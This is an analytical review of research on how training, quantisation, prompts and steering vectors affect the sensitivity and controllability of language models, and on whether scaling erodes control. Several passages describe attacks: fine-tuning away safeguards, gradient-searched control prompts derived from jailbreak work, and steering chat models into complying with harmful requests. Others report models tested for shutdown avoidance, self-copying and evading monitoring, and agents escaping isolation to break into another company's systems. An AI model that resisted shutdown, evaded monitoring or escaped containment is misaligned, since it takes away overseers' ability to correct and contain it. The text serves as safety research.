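Springer and colleagues prove that overtraining can occur in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network has two linear layers of d units, so its output is W₁·W₂·x for input x. Its task is to reproduce a fixed matrix made up of d independent features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. When training starts from very small weights, the network learns the features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Each feature i that it has not yet learned contributes σᵢ² to the loss.

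The network stores a feature of strength σ as a factor √σ in each layer. If noise with variance γ² disturbs every weight, the second layer's factor multiplies the noise in the first layer, and vice versa. Each of these products adds d·γ²·σ to the loss. Learning a feature therefore removes an error of σ² but adds a noise cost of 2·d·γ²·σ, and the loss under noise changes by

2·d·γ²·σ − σ²

This is negative for strong features and positive once σ is below 2·d·γ². Suppose that d is 4, γ is 0.25 and the features have strengths 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2, so that the threshold is 0.5:

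| Features learned | Loss without noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.20 | 5.45 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.05 |

Every feature the network learns makes it more sensitive, and the early ones add most of the sensitivity. Late features do net harm because the benefit of learning a feature shrinks with the square of its strength, while the harm from noise shrinks only in proportion to its strength.

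Fine-tuning changes the strength of every learned feature to the value the new task requires and leaves unlearned features at zero. If pre-training requires a strength of 0.4 and the new task requires 1, the squared error on the original task is 0.36 after fine-tuning. If the network had never learned the feature, the error would be 0.16. In general, learning a feature during pre-training increases the error on the original task after fine-tuning when the new task requires more than twice the original strength.

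A penalty on moving away from the pre-trained weights can reverse this. If the penalty stops the feature halfway, at 0.7, the error on the original task is 0.09, but the new task now also has an error of 0.09.

Springer and colleagues' claim that overtraining is inevitable in this setting holds only under their conditions. If γ in the example were below about 0.16, all four features would be worth learning even with noise. The fine-tuning result requires a new task that relies much more heavily on the late features, and nobody has shown that typical fine-tuning data makes a language model rely on them more in this way.

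### Quantisation damage and scaling laws for precision

Developers usually train with 16 bits per weight and may then store the finished model with 8, 4 or even 3. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured the damage from this rounding. They trained 465 language models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters and on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and quantised them to several precisions. For models trained with 16 bits, the added loss followed

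damage = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits after rounding. The constants C, a, b and c come from the fit. Because a and b are similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. If a and b were both 0.5, for instance, quadrupling the tokens would double the damage, but quadrupling both tokens and parameters would leave it unchanged. Removing bits increases the damage exponentially.

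Extra training data becomes harmful when it increases the loss from quantisation by more than it reduces the ordinary loss. As an invented example, suppose that for one model and precision, the part of the ordinary loss that data can reduce is 4/√D and the quantisation loss is 0.02·√D, with D in billions of tokens. Their sum is 0.71 at 50 billion tokens, falls to a minimum of 0.57 at 200 billion and returns to 0.71 at 800 billion. If an extra bit of precision halved the quantisation loss, the minimum would move to 400 billion. Kumar and colleagues observed the loss after quantisation rising with extra data in their smallest models at low precision. They note that developers had already trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 that are optimal for a fixed amount of training compute.

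A model can also train in low precision from the start. Kumar and colleagues found that this acts like a reduction in the number of parameters. When only the weights have low precision, the effective number is

N · (1 − e^(−P/k))

where k is another fitted constant. Training with low precision also made models less sensitive to later rounding, much as adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to altered inputs. Keeping the same capability then takes more parameters, so a developer pays for this tolerance with size. The fit puts the most economical training precision at 7 to 8 bits, and below 4 bits a model would need more than four times as many parameters. These laws predict loss only, because Kumar and colleagues did not test performance on tasks.

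### The edge of stability

One reason why sensitivity might grow lies in the training procedure. At each step, gradient descent moves every weight by the learning rate η times the slope of the loss. In a direction with curvature h, a weight at distance x from the minimum has slope h·x, so the next distance is

(1 − η·h)·x

The distance shrinks only if η·h is below 2. The simple feedback loop in the first section has the same condition, with η·h as the strength of the response. With a learning rate of 0.01, training is unstable in any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η = 200.

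Jeremy Cohen and others found in 2021 that when they used the whole dataset for every step, the sharpness tended to rise to this limit, 2/η, and then oscillate around it. They called this regime the edge of stability. Halving the learning rate doubles the limit, so the weights can then settle in a more sharply curved region.

The limit applies only during training, while the weights are still changing. The finished network keeps its curvature, but the sharpness measures that curvature in only one direction. If a network with a million weights had a curvature of 200 in one direction and zero in all others, its average curvature would be 0.0002, and random noise in the weights would hardly affect it. Curvature with respect to the weights also does not measure how the network responds to altered inputs.

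Language models may not follow the rule exactly either. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point out that language model training uses random batches, usually includes each text only once, and adapts the step size for each weight. They consider the evidence consistent with an edge of stability in these models, but not proof of one.

### Learning-rate decay as a rival explanation

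Developers almost always lower the learning rate during pre-training. If a lower rate permits higher curvature, this decay could cause the sensitivity that earlier studies attributed to the amount of data. Researchers can test this with a common schedule that keeps the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) examined hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. One of these models, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its quantisation error rose early in this phase, stayed nearly flat for the rest of it, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. By the end of the constant phase, SmolLM3 had been trained on over 3,000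 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than OLMo-1B's when its overtraining began.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter model and began lowering the learning rate at different points, from 12 to 100 billion tokens. The final quantisation errors were similar. Average curvature followed the same course as quantisation error, staying stable while the learning rate was constant and rising as it decayed. But sharpness rose early, while the learning rate was still constant and curvature in the other directions was low, so it was a poorer guide to quantisation error.

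They then repeated part of the analysis by Kumar and colleagues. With the original cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, damage again grew with the amount of data. With a constant learning rate and a late decay, damage did not grow for a 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly for a 70-million-parameter one. The amount of data therefore mattered much less than the original law implied, though the result for the smaller model suggests it may still have some effect.

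The same objection applies to the small-model experiments of Springer and colleagues. Every run ends at a learning rate of zero, but under a cosine schedule a run that is 32 times as long also takes about 32 times as many steps at low rates. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of more text from the effect of more steps at a low rate.

Rofin and colleagues extended the explanation to fine-tuning. They perturbed the weights of checkpoints from five language models and measured how much the predictions changed. In the two models with a late learning rate decay, SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply during the decay. When they fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints, the loss of general skills also jumped at that point.

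A short calculation shows why curvature and the fine-tuning rate have similar effects. For a slope g and curvature h, one step moves the weights by η·g and lowers the loss by η·g²·(1 − η·h/2). The distance moved per unit of improvement is therefore

1 / (g·(1 − η·h/2))

If η·h rises from 0.2 to 1.6, the weights move 4.5 times as far for the same improvement, whether because the step is larger or because the starting point is more sharply curved. Larger movements can overwrite more of what the model learned before. Consistent with this, Rofin and colleagues found in four 1-billion-parameter models that fine-tuning at a lower learning rate preserved more general skill at the same training loss. They did not compare performance on new instructions.

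They acknowledge that their evidence for decay as the cause is correlational. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the schedule themselves, but their experiments concern quantisation and small models. A simple rule about the current learning rate also doesn't fit every finding. In one comparison, a cosine run with a high peak rate had both a lower loss and a lower quantisation error than runs with a late decay.

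*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) independently supports a link between longer pre-training and fragile fine-tuning. It tested whether fine-tuning runs still reached similar solutions after a slight disturbance. Longer pre-training could make similar solutions less likely for language models, including OLMo, but it made small vision models more stable.

Even if learning-rate decay is the main cause, some trade-off remains, because decay also lowers the loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 1-billion-parameter models trained with little or no decay often did as well after fine-tuning as models trained with more decay, or better, despite looking worse beforehand. In a run of 2 trillion tokens, the model with decay had the lower loss and slightly better task scores before fine-tuning. The better schedule depends on whether someone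 will alter the weights later.

Some methods improve this trade-off. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that, at similar loss, quantisation did less damage to models trained with a higher peak learning rate. They also averaged the weights of successive checkpoints from a run at a constant learning rate. The averaged model was worse than models trained with learning rate decay at full precision, but better than all of them after rounding to 3 bits.

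### Longer training and larger models

Longer training and larger size both make a model more capable, but they seem to affect weight sensitivity in opposite directions. Kumar and colleagues found that larger models lost less from quantisation when trained on the same amount of data. Springer and colleagues found overtraining in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model but not in the 7-billion-parameter one. Their comparison is less informative, because at 3 trillion tokens the smaller model has seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter and the larger only about 430. If overtraining began at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, it would begin in the larger model at about 17 trillion tokens.

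The formula for quantisation damage is less reassuring. It predicts that a larger model can use more data before extra text becomes harmful, but that this limit grows more slowly than the number of parameters, because each additional token improves a model less when it has already seen a lot of text. In the invented example above, with both exponents at 0.5, quadrupling the parameters would only double the limit, from 200 to 400 billion tokens. This prediction extrapolates from small models and has the same problem with the learning-rate schedule.

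Small models trained for a very long time are probably the most sensitive to changes in their weights. Developers train small models this way because they are cheap to run, and quantise them for the same reason.

### Consequences for control

A sensitive network is easier to change, but not necessarily in the way its developers want. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new features and to forget old ones. After the longest pre-training, OLMo-1B followed instructions less well, even though the fine-tuning was meant to teach it to follow them.

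Safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, depend on the same weights as skills. When fine-tuning or quantisation damages skills more in a sensitive network, it could therefore damage safeguards more too. This is an inference from the results on skills. Springer et al. and Rofin et al. fine-tuned base models and measured general abilities, but did not test whether safeguards survived.

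A low fine-tuning rate protects against accidental damage of this kind, but not against someone who fine-tunes a released model to remove its safeguards, because that person chooses the rate. Large steps would also degrade some of the model's skills, but the attacker may accept losing a few percent of benchmark performance.

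## Controllability of language models through prompts and activations

People who use a language model rarely change its weights. They steer it by adding text to its input or, if they can access its internals, by adding vectors to its activations. For a linear system, the controllability Gramian gives the effort needed to reach each state. Language models are too nonlinear for that, so researchers search for inputs that produce the desired result or sample inputs at random.

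### Next tokens that a prompt can produce

Bhargava and colleagues divide the text a model reads into a fixed text and up to k control tokens, which the person steering the model places before the fixed text. The reachable set contains every output that some choice of control tokens makes the model produce directly after the fixed text. They have the model always pick its most likely next token to remove chance, and they exclude the trivial solution in which the person steering writes the answer themselves.

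The experiments used Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b with short passages from Wikipedia, and looked for control sequences that would produce one particular next token. For sequences of four or more tokens, the search used greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that uses gradients to choose which prompt token to swap.

| Target token | Reached with at most 10 control tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | Over 97% (all three models) |
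| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | Over 85% (all three models) |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% (Falcon-7b) |

The top row is the least surprising, since a model often predicts the true next token with little help. The bottom row is more informative. Among the targets that were reached, unlikely tokens needed about as many control tokens as likely ones, and some of the least likely became the most likely with four or fewer control tokens. A prompt may therefore be able to produce an output even if the model ordinarily gives it a low probability.

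All these figures are lower bounds, because a suitable prompt may exist even when the search fails to find one. They also concern a single token, and steering a whole paragraph may be much harder. The figures also do not show whether more capable models are easier to control. Llama and Falcon divide text into tokens differently, with vocabularies of about 30,000 and 65,000, so Bhargava and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly.

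### A limit for one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues analysed a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information across tokens, to prove that some outputs are unreachable. At each position, the layer computes a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens. Control tokens can move this average towards a target, but the fixed tokens still shift it towards their own vectors.

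Let q be the size of the part of the output that points away from the target when the layer reads only the fixed text. No choice of k control tokens can produce the target if, at any position,

g·q > k·e^s·v

Here g is the total weight of the fixed tokens before averaging, s is the highest attention score a control token can receive, and v is the length of the longest vector it can contribute. The left side is the total pull away from the target, and the right side is the most that k control tokens can cancel. The largest singular values of the layer's weight matrices limit s and v.

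Suppose the fixed text has 100 tokens, each with a weight of 1, and that q is 1 and v is 2. If s is 1, each control token can cancel at most 5.4 of the total pull of 100, so at least 19 are needed. If s is 5, a single token could cancel up to 297, so the theorem excludes nothing. Because s appears in an exponent, the bound is only useful for layers whose attention scores stay small.

The theorem covers exact output vectors of one layer. A real model stacks many layers with other components between them, and many vectors lead to the same next token, so the theorem does not identify any sentence that a model cannot be made to write. It does imply that a longer fixed text can require more control tokens. Larger weights raise the limit for anyone who can add tokens, whatever their purpose.

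### What sampling can guarantee

Bhargava and colleagues look for one prompt that works, while Cheng and colleagues study what happens across the requests that users might plausibly make. They draw requests at random, run the dialogue and record a property of the reply, such as its formality. They divide the range of that property into N bins.

If a random request lands in a certain bin with probability p or more, then m requests all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any such bin is at most N times as large. Keeping that chance below δ therefore takes at least

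m = ln(N/δ) / (−ln(1 − p))

requests, and never fewer than N. With ten bins and both p and δ at 0.05, this is 104 requests. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works.

Controllability concerns all starting contexts, so Cheng and colleagues repeat the procedure for many random openings and keep only the bins that the model reached from every one. If up to a tenth of openings may fail and the two remaining error settings are both 0.05, their formula requires 57 openings. A mistake at any opening can invalidate the result, so each opening needs a stricter δ. With δ at 0.001, each opening takes 180 requests, so the full procedure takes about 10,000 dialogues to reach an overall confidence of about 90%.

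The guarantee does not cover outputs rarer than p. If one request in a hundred triggers some behaviour, a test with 104 requests misses it about 35% of the time. Cheng and colleagues suggest applying the method to safety, with two bins for safe and unsafe replies. Such a test would measure safety well for typical users, but not for an attacker who searches for the rare prompt that works, unless the sampled requests resembled that attacker's.

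### How often small models were controllable

In the main experiment, a user asked for a story with a formality score between 0 and 1, and a separate model scored the result. After each turn, the user told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. Cheng and colleagues counted a model as fully controllable if it could reach the whole range from at least 90% of openings within five turns.

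None of the three models tested met this standard without examples in the prompt. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B met it, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B followed requests most closely, with a median error of 0.09.

Feedback often made the models overshoot. If a user wants 0.5, gets 0.8 and, after complaining, gets 0.35, the model has moved 0.45 to correct an error of 0.3. In the simple feedback loop of the first section, this is a response strength of 1.5, not far below 2, where deviations stop dying out.

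Results on other tasks varied widely. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when users asked for an even or odd number, or for a string of a given length. Image generators did worse. The best, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.5 when users asked for between 0 and 20 objects. Placing an object in a given part of the picture was harder still, and colour saturation was not controllable in any of the generators. Controllability therefore depends on the model, the task, the way of asking and the set of openings, and Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees do not carry over when any of these changes.

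### Steering vectors and their cost

A steering vector offers finer adjustment than a prompt, because its strength can take any value. The simplest recipe records a layer's activations h while the model processes texts that show the wanted behaviour and texts that do not. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector v. When the model is in use, the program replaces h at that layer with

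h + r·v

where r sets the strength. Other recipes use the direction in which the two kinds of text differ most, or train a classifier to tell them apart.

Adding the same vector to every reply also disturbs the model's other abilities. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive bounds on both effects. They score the wanted behaviour B from −1 (never) to +1 (always) and define helpfulness P as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. In simplified form, the bounds are

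B ≥ tanh(a·r + artanh B₀)

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·t·(1 + c²·r²/2))

B₀ and P₀ are the values without steering. The constant a is larger when the vector separates wanted from unwanted answers more cleanly, and c is larger when the vector adds more noise to unrelated answers. The number t, between 0 and 1, describes how tight the second bound is. (The proof gives a value for a that is half the one in the published theorem, but this does not affect the shape of the curve.)

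For small r, the bound on behaviour rises in proportion to r, while the bound on helpfulness falls with r². The difference arises because a model exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities. A good steering vector raises the scores of all wanted answers relative to unwanted ones, so the logarithm of their odds grows steadily with r. On an unrelated question, the same vector raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers others. If the scores of two wrong answers shift by +x and −x, the first-order changes cancel, and their combined weight goes from 2 to e^x + e^(−x), which is about 2 + x².

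This suggests that some steering strength is best. As an example, we can treat both bounds as exact and set t = 1, a = 1 and c = 0.5. These values of a and c are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues obtained by fitting such curves to their data. Without steering, the model behaves as wanted 25% of the time (B₀ = −0.5) and answers 80% of questions correctly.

| Strength r | Wanted behaviour | Correct answer | Both, if independent |
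|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 71% | 78% | 56% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 57% | 57% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 31% | 31% |

The chance of getting both the wanted behaviour and a correct answer is highest at a strength of about 2.1. Raising the strength from 0 to 1 increases wanted behaviour by 46 points and lowers correct answers by 2, while raising it from 2 to 4 brings a 5-point increase and a 16-point reduction. With a vector that separates answers half as well (a = 0.5), the best strength rises to about 3, where the chance of getting both is only 57%.

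The theorem proves less than the table suggests, because it only gives an upper limit on helpfulness. In Wolf and colleagues' data, t was at most 0.5. With t = 0.5 in the example, the limit stays above the original 80% until r exceeds 2.8, so the theorem does not prove any loss at the best strength. It also can't rule out a large loss there. The claim that mild steering reduces helpfulness only slightly depends on experiments.

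Wolf and colleagues ran these experiments mainly on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered the safety-trained chat version the opposite way. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the typical behaviour in every case. At that strength, the models' accuracy on exam questions fell only moderately. Their scores on programming tasks were also highest near zero strength and fell as steering increased in either direction.

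Tests of the assumptions gave mixed support. For small r, the change in the model's last layer was proportional to r, as the theory requires. On unrelated questions, the scores of wrong answers rose or fell relative to the score of the correct answer. These changes were roughly normally distributed, with a spread that grew in proportion to r.

The evidence on separation is weaker. The theorem requires a gap between every wanted and every unwanted answer, but Wolf and colleagues measured the distance between the averages of the two groups, which can be large even if the groups overlap. They also chose the groups by listing the 40 most likely tokens with steering and the 40 most likely without it. This made some separation almost certain, because they counted the tokens that the vector promotes as its target. Even so, they estimated the constant that governs the rise at 0.1 to 0.4 with this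 method, compared with 0.5 to 3 from fitting the observed behaviour. The predicted curve has the right shape, but the measured separation does not explain its steepness.

### Fine control and oversteering

A vector that produces a general attitude may fail to produce a particular phrase. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested the same goals at three levels of detail. For the trait of autonomy, the broad goal was to express it at all, the intermediate goal was to express it through self-directed choices, and the exact goal was to include the word "self-authored". An automatic judge rated how well each reply met the goal, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text, and the three ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 4. For personality traits in Gemma-2-9B, the scores were:

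| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 |
| Vector from the difference of averages | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Vector trained on preferred answers | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Vectors did as well as prompts at the broad level. For exact wording, the simple vector was ineffective, and the trained vector also scored below 1 in the two other models, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters. A likely reason is that a prompt can name the required word, while a vector averaged over many texts mostly captures what they have in common.

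Stronger steering cannot make up for this. As Xu and colleagues increased the steering strength, replies expressed broad concepts more clearly but eventually followed instructions less well and became less fluent. When the target was exact wording, the concept score often stayed low even after the replies had deteriorated.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) mapped the useful range of steering strengths in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They generated 1.4 million steered replies for 150 concepts and had another model classify each reply as understeered if the concept was missing, oversteered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently, or successful if it expressed the concept and answered coherently. As steering strength increased, understeered replies became less common and oversteered replies more common, while the success rate rose and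 then fell.

Overall success was only 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the type of vector, and 7% to 15% for surface features such as emojis or capital letters. These rates appear to pool all strengths, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would do better. But the right strength varies. Some concepts went from understeered to oversteered within a narrow range of strengths, and in two of the models one type of vector needed about 20 times as much strength as another.

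An operator who must tune a steering vector's strength for each concept and prompt has less control than the vector's average effect suggests. Fan and colleagues reduced the need for tuning by predicting the outcome from the model's activations over the first six tokens. Their predictor scored about 0.7, where 1 is perfect, on concepts it had not seen.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar rise and fall with 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The target trait itself became weaker when they steered the model too strongly. Under the bound of Wolf and colleagues, the wanted behaviour instead approaches certainty, but that bound compares only wanted and unwanted answers, which leaves out replies that have turned into nonsense. It also assumes that the change in the last layer stays proportional to r.

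Results also depended on the type of behaviour. Steering slightly outperformed prompts for personality traits (trait scores of 91 against 88 out of 100), but did far worse at imitating public figures (51 against 89), which requires specific knowledge. Average coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompts. The steering average seems to include excessive steering strengths, so it probably overstates how much careful steering reduces coherence. Bas and Novak also found that the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector worked. They measured separation differently from Wolf and colleagues, but the result suggests that operators cannot easily calculate a vector's effect in advance.

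### Steerability and model size

Cheng and colleagues repeated the formality task with versions of Qwen that had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that larger models were more steerable, which is evidence against the idea that more capable models are harder to direct. The share of the formality range that the models could reach rose up to the largest size. Calibration improved mostly between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then levelled off. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for formality chosen at random.

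Hoscilowicz measured how much a short addition to the prompt changes the behaviour of Qwen3 models of two sizes. He used 76 scenarios designed to elicit behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying or evading monitoring. One addition told the model to complete its objective without interruption, and the other told it not to deceive or resist being overridden. GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply showed the unwanted behaviour. Steerability is the difference between the rates of unwanted behaviour under the two additions. The Base models have not been trained to follow instructions, the Instruct models have, and the Thinking models are also optimised for long reasoning.

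| Qwen3 version | Encouraging text, 4B / 30B | Forbidding text, 4B / 30B | Gap in points, 4B / 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.9% / 60.0% | 23.5% / 25.4% | 42.4 / 34.7 |
| Instruct | 71.8% / 81.7% | 4.2% / 2.8% | 67.6 / 78.9 |
| Thinking | 81.7% / 73.2% | 9.9% / 4.2% | 71.8 / 69.0 |

The gap grew with size for Instruct models and shrank for the other two, but none of these changes is large compared with chance variation. The percentages for the Instruct and Thinking models match counts out of 71 replies, so the 11-point increase for Instruct amounts to eight replies and the decrease for Thinking to two. If the replies were independent, the standard error of the Instruct increase would be about 8 points. Hoscilowicz advises against interpreting differences of a few points. Training to follow instructions had a much clearer effect than size, raising the gap by at least 25 points at both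 sizes.

The earlier research that these papers cite also has mixed results. Hoscilowicz cites work by Daniel Beaglehole and others in which newer and larger models were more steerable under some interventions. Bas and Novak cite work by Miehling and others in which larger models were not necessarily more steerable, and many models were easier to steer in one direction than in the other.

Comparing two models would not establish whether capability trades off against controllability, even if the difference between them were large. Suppose that a more capable model completes attacks nobody asked for in 30% of simulated runs, and a less capable one does so in 6%. The models differ in their training as well as their capability, so either could explain the gap. The rate of completed attacks also depends on skill. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but the stronger one always succeeded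 and the weaker one succeeded in only a fifth of its attempts, the results would be the same. The test also doesn't measure steerability, which is how much an instruction changes a model's behavior, because it records only what the models do unasked.

### Raising authorised steerability alone

Hoscilowicz's gap combines two kinds of steerability that a developer would want to move in opposite directions. If the forbidding text is treated as an authorised instruction and the encouraging text as an attacker's, the larger Thinking model did better than the smaller one on both. Unwanted behaviour fell from 9.9% to 4.2% under the forbidding text and from 81.7% to 73.2% under the encouraging text, yet the gap shrank. In the Instruct models, both kinds of steerability rose with size. Each change amounts to only a few replies, but the changes illustrate why a single steerability score cannot show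 whether a model is becoming safer.

Most of the available methods can be used either to make a model safer or to make it less safe. The algorithm that Bhargava and colleagues used to find control tokens came from research by Andy Zou and others on prompts that break safety training. Wolf and colleagues' vectors could make the basic model refuse harmful requests and make the chat model comply with them. In Bas and Novak's experiments, the behaviours for which steering improved most on prompting included unwanted ones such as sycophancy and power seeking, and steering raised the hallucination score by over 60 points.

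Authorised steerability can be higher than unauthorised steerability if the operator has a means of control that attackers lack. When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can control the model only through prompts, while the company can also adjust activations, retrain the model and monitor its use. Hoscilowicz considers this the only widely used way to keep authorised steerability high and unauthorised steerability lower. Keeping the weights private does not stop attacks through prompts. The earlier section on measured robustness covers the success rates of these attacks.

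Wolf and others showed earlier that sufficiently long prompts can undo the alignment of a model whose weights and activations stay fixed. Changing the activations may give the operator an advantage even against these attacks. Wolf and colleagues now prove that a strong enough steering vector restores the wanted behaviour under any such prompt, if the vector still separates wanted from unwanted answers under that prompt.

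Restoring the behaviour reduces capability. Suppose that, in the example above, an attacker's prompt cuts the chance of the wanted behaviour without steering from 25% to 0.7%. To bring the chance with steering back to 95%, the operator has to raise the strength from 2 to just under 4, which lowers the share of correct answers to other questions from 73% to 58%. The operator could limit this loss with Conditional Activation Steering, which can apply the vector only when a request looks dangerous, but an attacker could then try to disguise the request.

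Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can do everything its developer can, so separating the two kinds of steerability is much harder. Hoscilowicz discusses three proposals:

- Unlearning removes a dangerous ability from the weights, so that neither side can elicit it. The rest of the model stays steerable, but the developer gives up that part of its capability.
- Encrypted execution would let people run a model without being able to read or alter its weights. Computing on encrypted numbers is still orders of magnitude too slow for large models.
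- Tamper-resistant weights would sit in a sharply curved region of the loss, where even a little fine-tuning damages the model's general abilities.

The last proposal deliberately makes the model more sensitive to weight changes, a property the previous section described as a defect. This is meant to make unauthorised steering harder, but it would presumably hinder legitimate fine-tuning too. Hoscilowicz regards it as a deterrent rather than a complete defence.

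## What a trade-off would mean for scaling

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computation. The argument that scaling must eventually erode control has three premises:

1. A more capable model responds more strongly to its inputs.
2. A system that responds more strongly has smaller margins.
3. The margin a model needs does not shrink as models grow.

If all three assumptions are true, margins shrink with scale while the required margin stays the same or rises, so there is a largest safe scale. The argument also assumes that margins keep shrinking until they reach the requirement. For example, a margin that falls from 8 and levels off at 4 would never reach a requirement of 3.

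### Objections to the premises

The first premise is plausible because a capable model has to notice small differences that matter. But it also has to ignore differences that don't matter, and some gains in capability come from ignoring them better. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model had to add the number for one named word to a running total. The researchers then replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100, even if it had over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete far longer calculations, so here greater capability came with less sensitivity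 to a disturbance.

Premise 2 holds for the linear networks that Pasqualetti and colleagues studied, but not if a designer can freely amplify the inputs or make the links very asymmetric. A classifier's guaranteed margin can also widen as it responds more steeply, if its score gap grows faster than its Lipschitz constant. The law of robustness suggests that larger networks can be smoother. The learning-rate schedule may explain much of the overtraining effect that looked like direct evidence for the premise.

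The third premise leaves out that developers can control a model's surroundings. A model that cannot read web pages does not need to withstand malicious ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, because the company cannot yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm. But restrictions make a model less useful, and a capable model may get around them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone.

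These objections mean that the conclusion does not follow from general principles, but margins could still be unsafe at larger scales. Someone has to measure how they change.

### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose the margin starts at twice the required level and falls by 10% with each doubling of scale. After n doublings it is 2·0.9ⁿ times the requirement, so it stays above the required level for about 6.6 doublings, or 96-fold growth. This number depends heavily on the rate of decline. At 5% per doubling, the margin is sufficient for 13.5 doublings (about 12,000-fold growth), and at 20%, for only 3.1 (ninefold). A new training method that widened all margins by half would add 3.8 doublings to the original 6.6.

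In a second case, the margin grows but attackers' resources grow faster. Suppose a successful attack costs ten times what attackers can afford, and each new generation of models raises that cost by 50% while attackers' budgets double. The attack becomes affordable after about eight generations, even though each model is harder to attack than the last. Stopping at the present scale would not help, because an unchanged model could safely stay in service for only 3.3 generations before attackers could afford to attack it.

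In the third case, a developer can always keep the required margin by using a fixed multiple of the ordinary training compute. If the multiple is 4 and available compute doubles every year, a developer who keeps the margin is two years behind an equally funded rival who does not. No scale is unsafe in principle, but competition may discourage developers from using the extra compute. If the multiple grew by 15% with each doubling, it would rise from 4 to about 65 after 20 doublings, and the extra compute required would limit scale.

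| Case | Margin in larger models, with the same training method and attack | Further measurement needed | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling margin | Falls | Whether more robustness training restores it | Scale |
| Faster attackers | Rises | Cost of a successful attack compared with attackers' budgets over time | Time in service |
| Margin at a price | Falls unless the developer pays | Compute needed to hold the margin, at several sizes | Cost |

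To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to train models of several sizes by the same method and find the smallest disturbance that makes each one fail. They would then repeat the search with increasing amounts of robustness training. The third case applies if a constant multiple of compute restores the margin at every size, and the first applies if no amount of compute restores it. Laboratory tests alone cannot identify the second case, because it depends on attackers' resources. Howe and colleagues fitted scaling laws relating robustness to compute, which give part of the answer for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

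### Longer tasks raise the requirement

People give more capable models longer tasks, which have more steps that can fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task, then a task of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. At 99.9% per step, the success rate is 90% for 100-step tasks but only 37% for 1,000-step tasks. Reaching 90% on 1,000-step tasks would require a failure rate of about one step in 9,500.

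The extra margin needed to make failures rarer depends on how the disturbances are distributed. Suppose a step fails when a random disturbance is larger than the margin. If disturbances are normally distributed, cutting failures from 0.1% to 0.01% of steps takes 18% more margin. If large disturbances are more common, so that their probability falls only with the square of their size, the same cut takes 3.2 times the original margin. In the first case above, if the required margin rose by 5% with each doubling, the available margin would fall below it after 4.5 doublings instead of 6.6.

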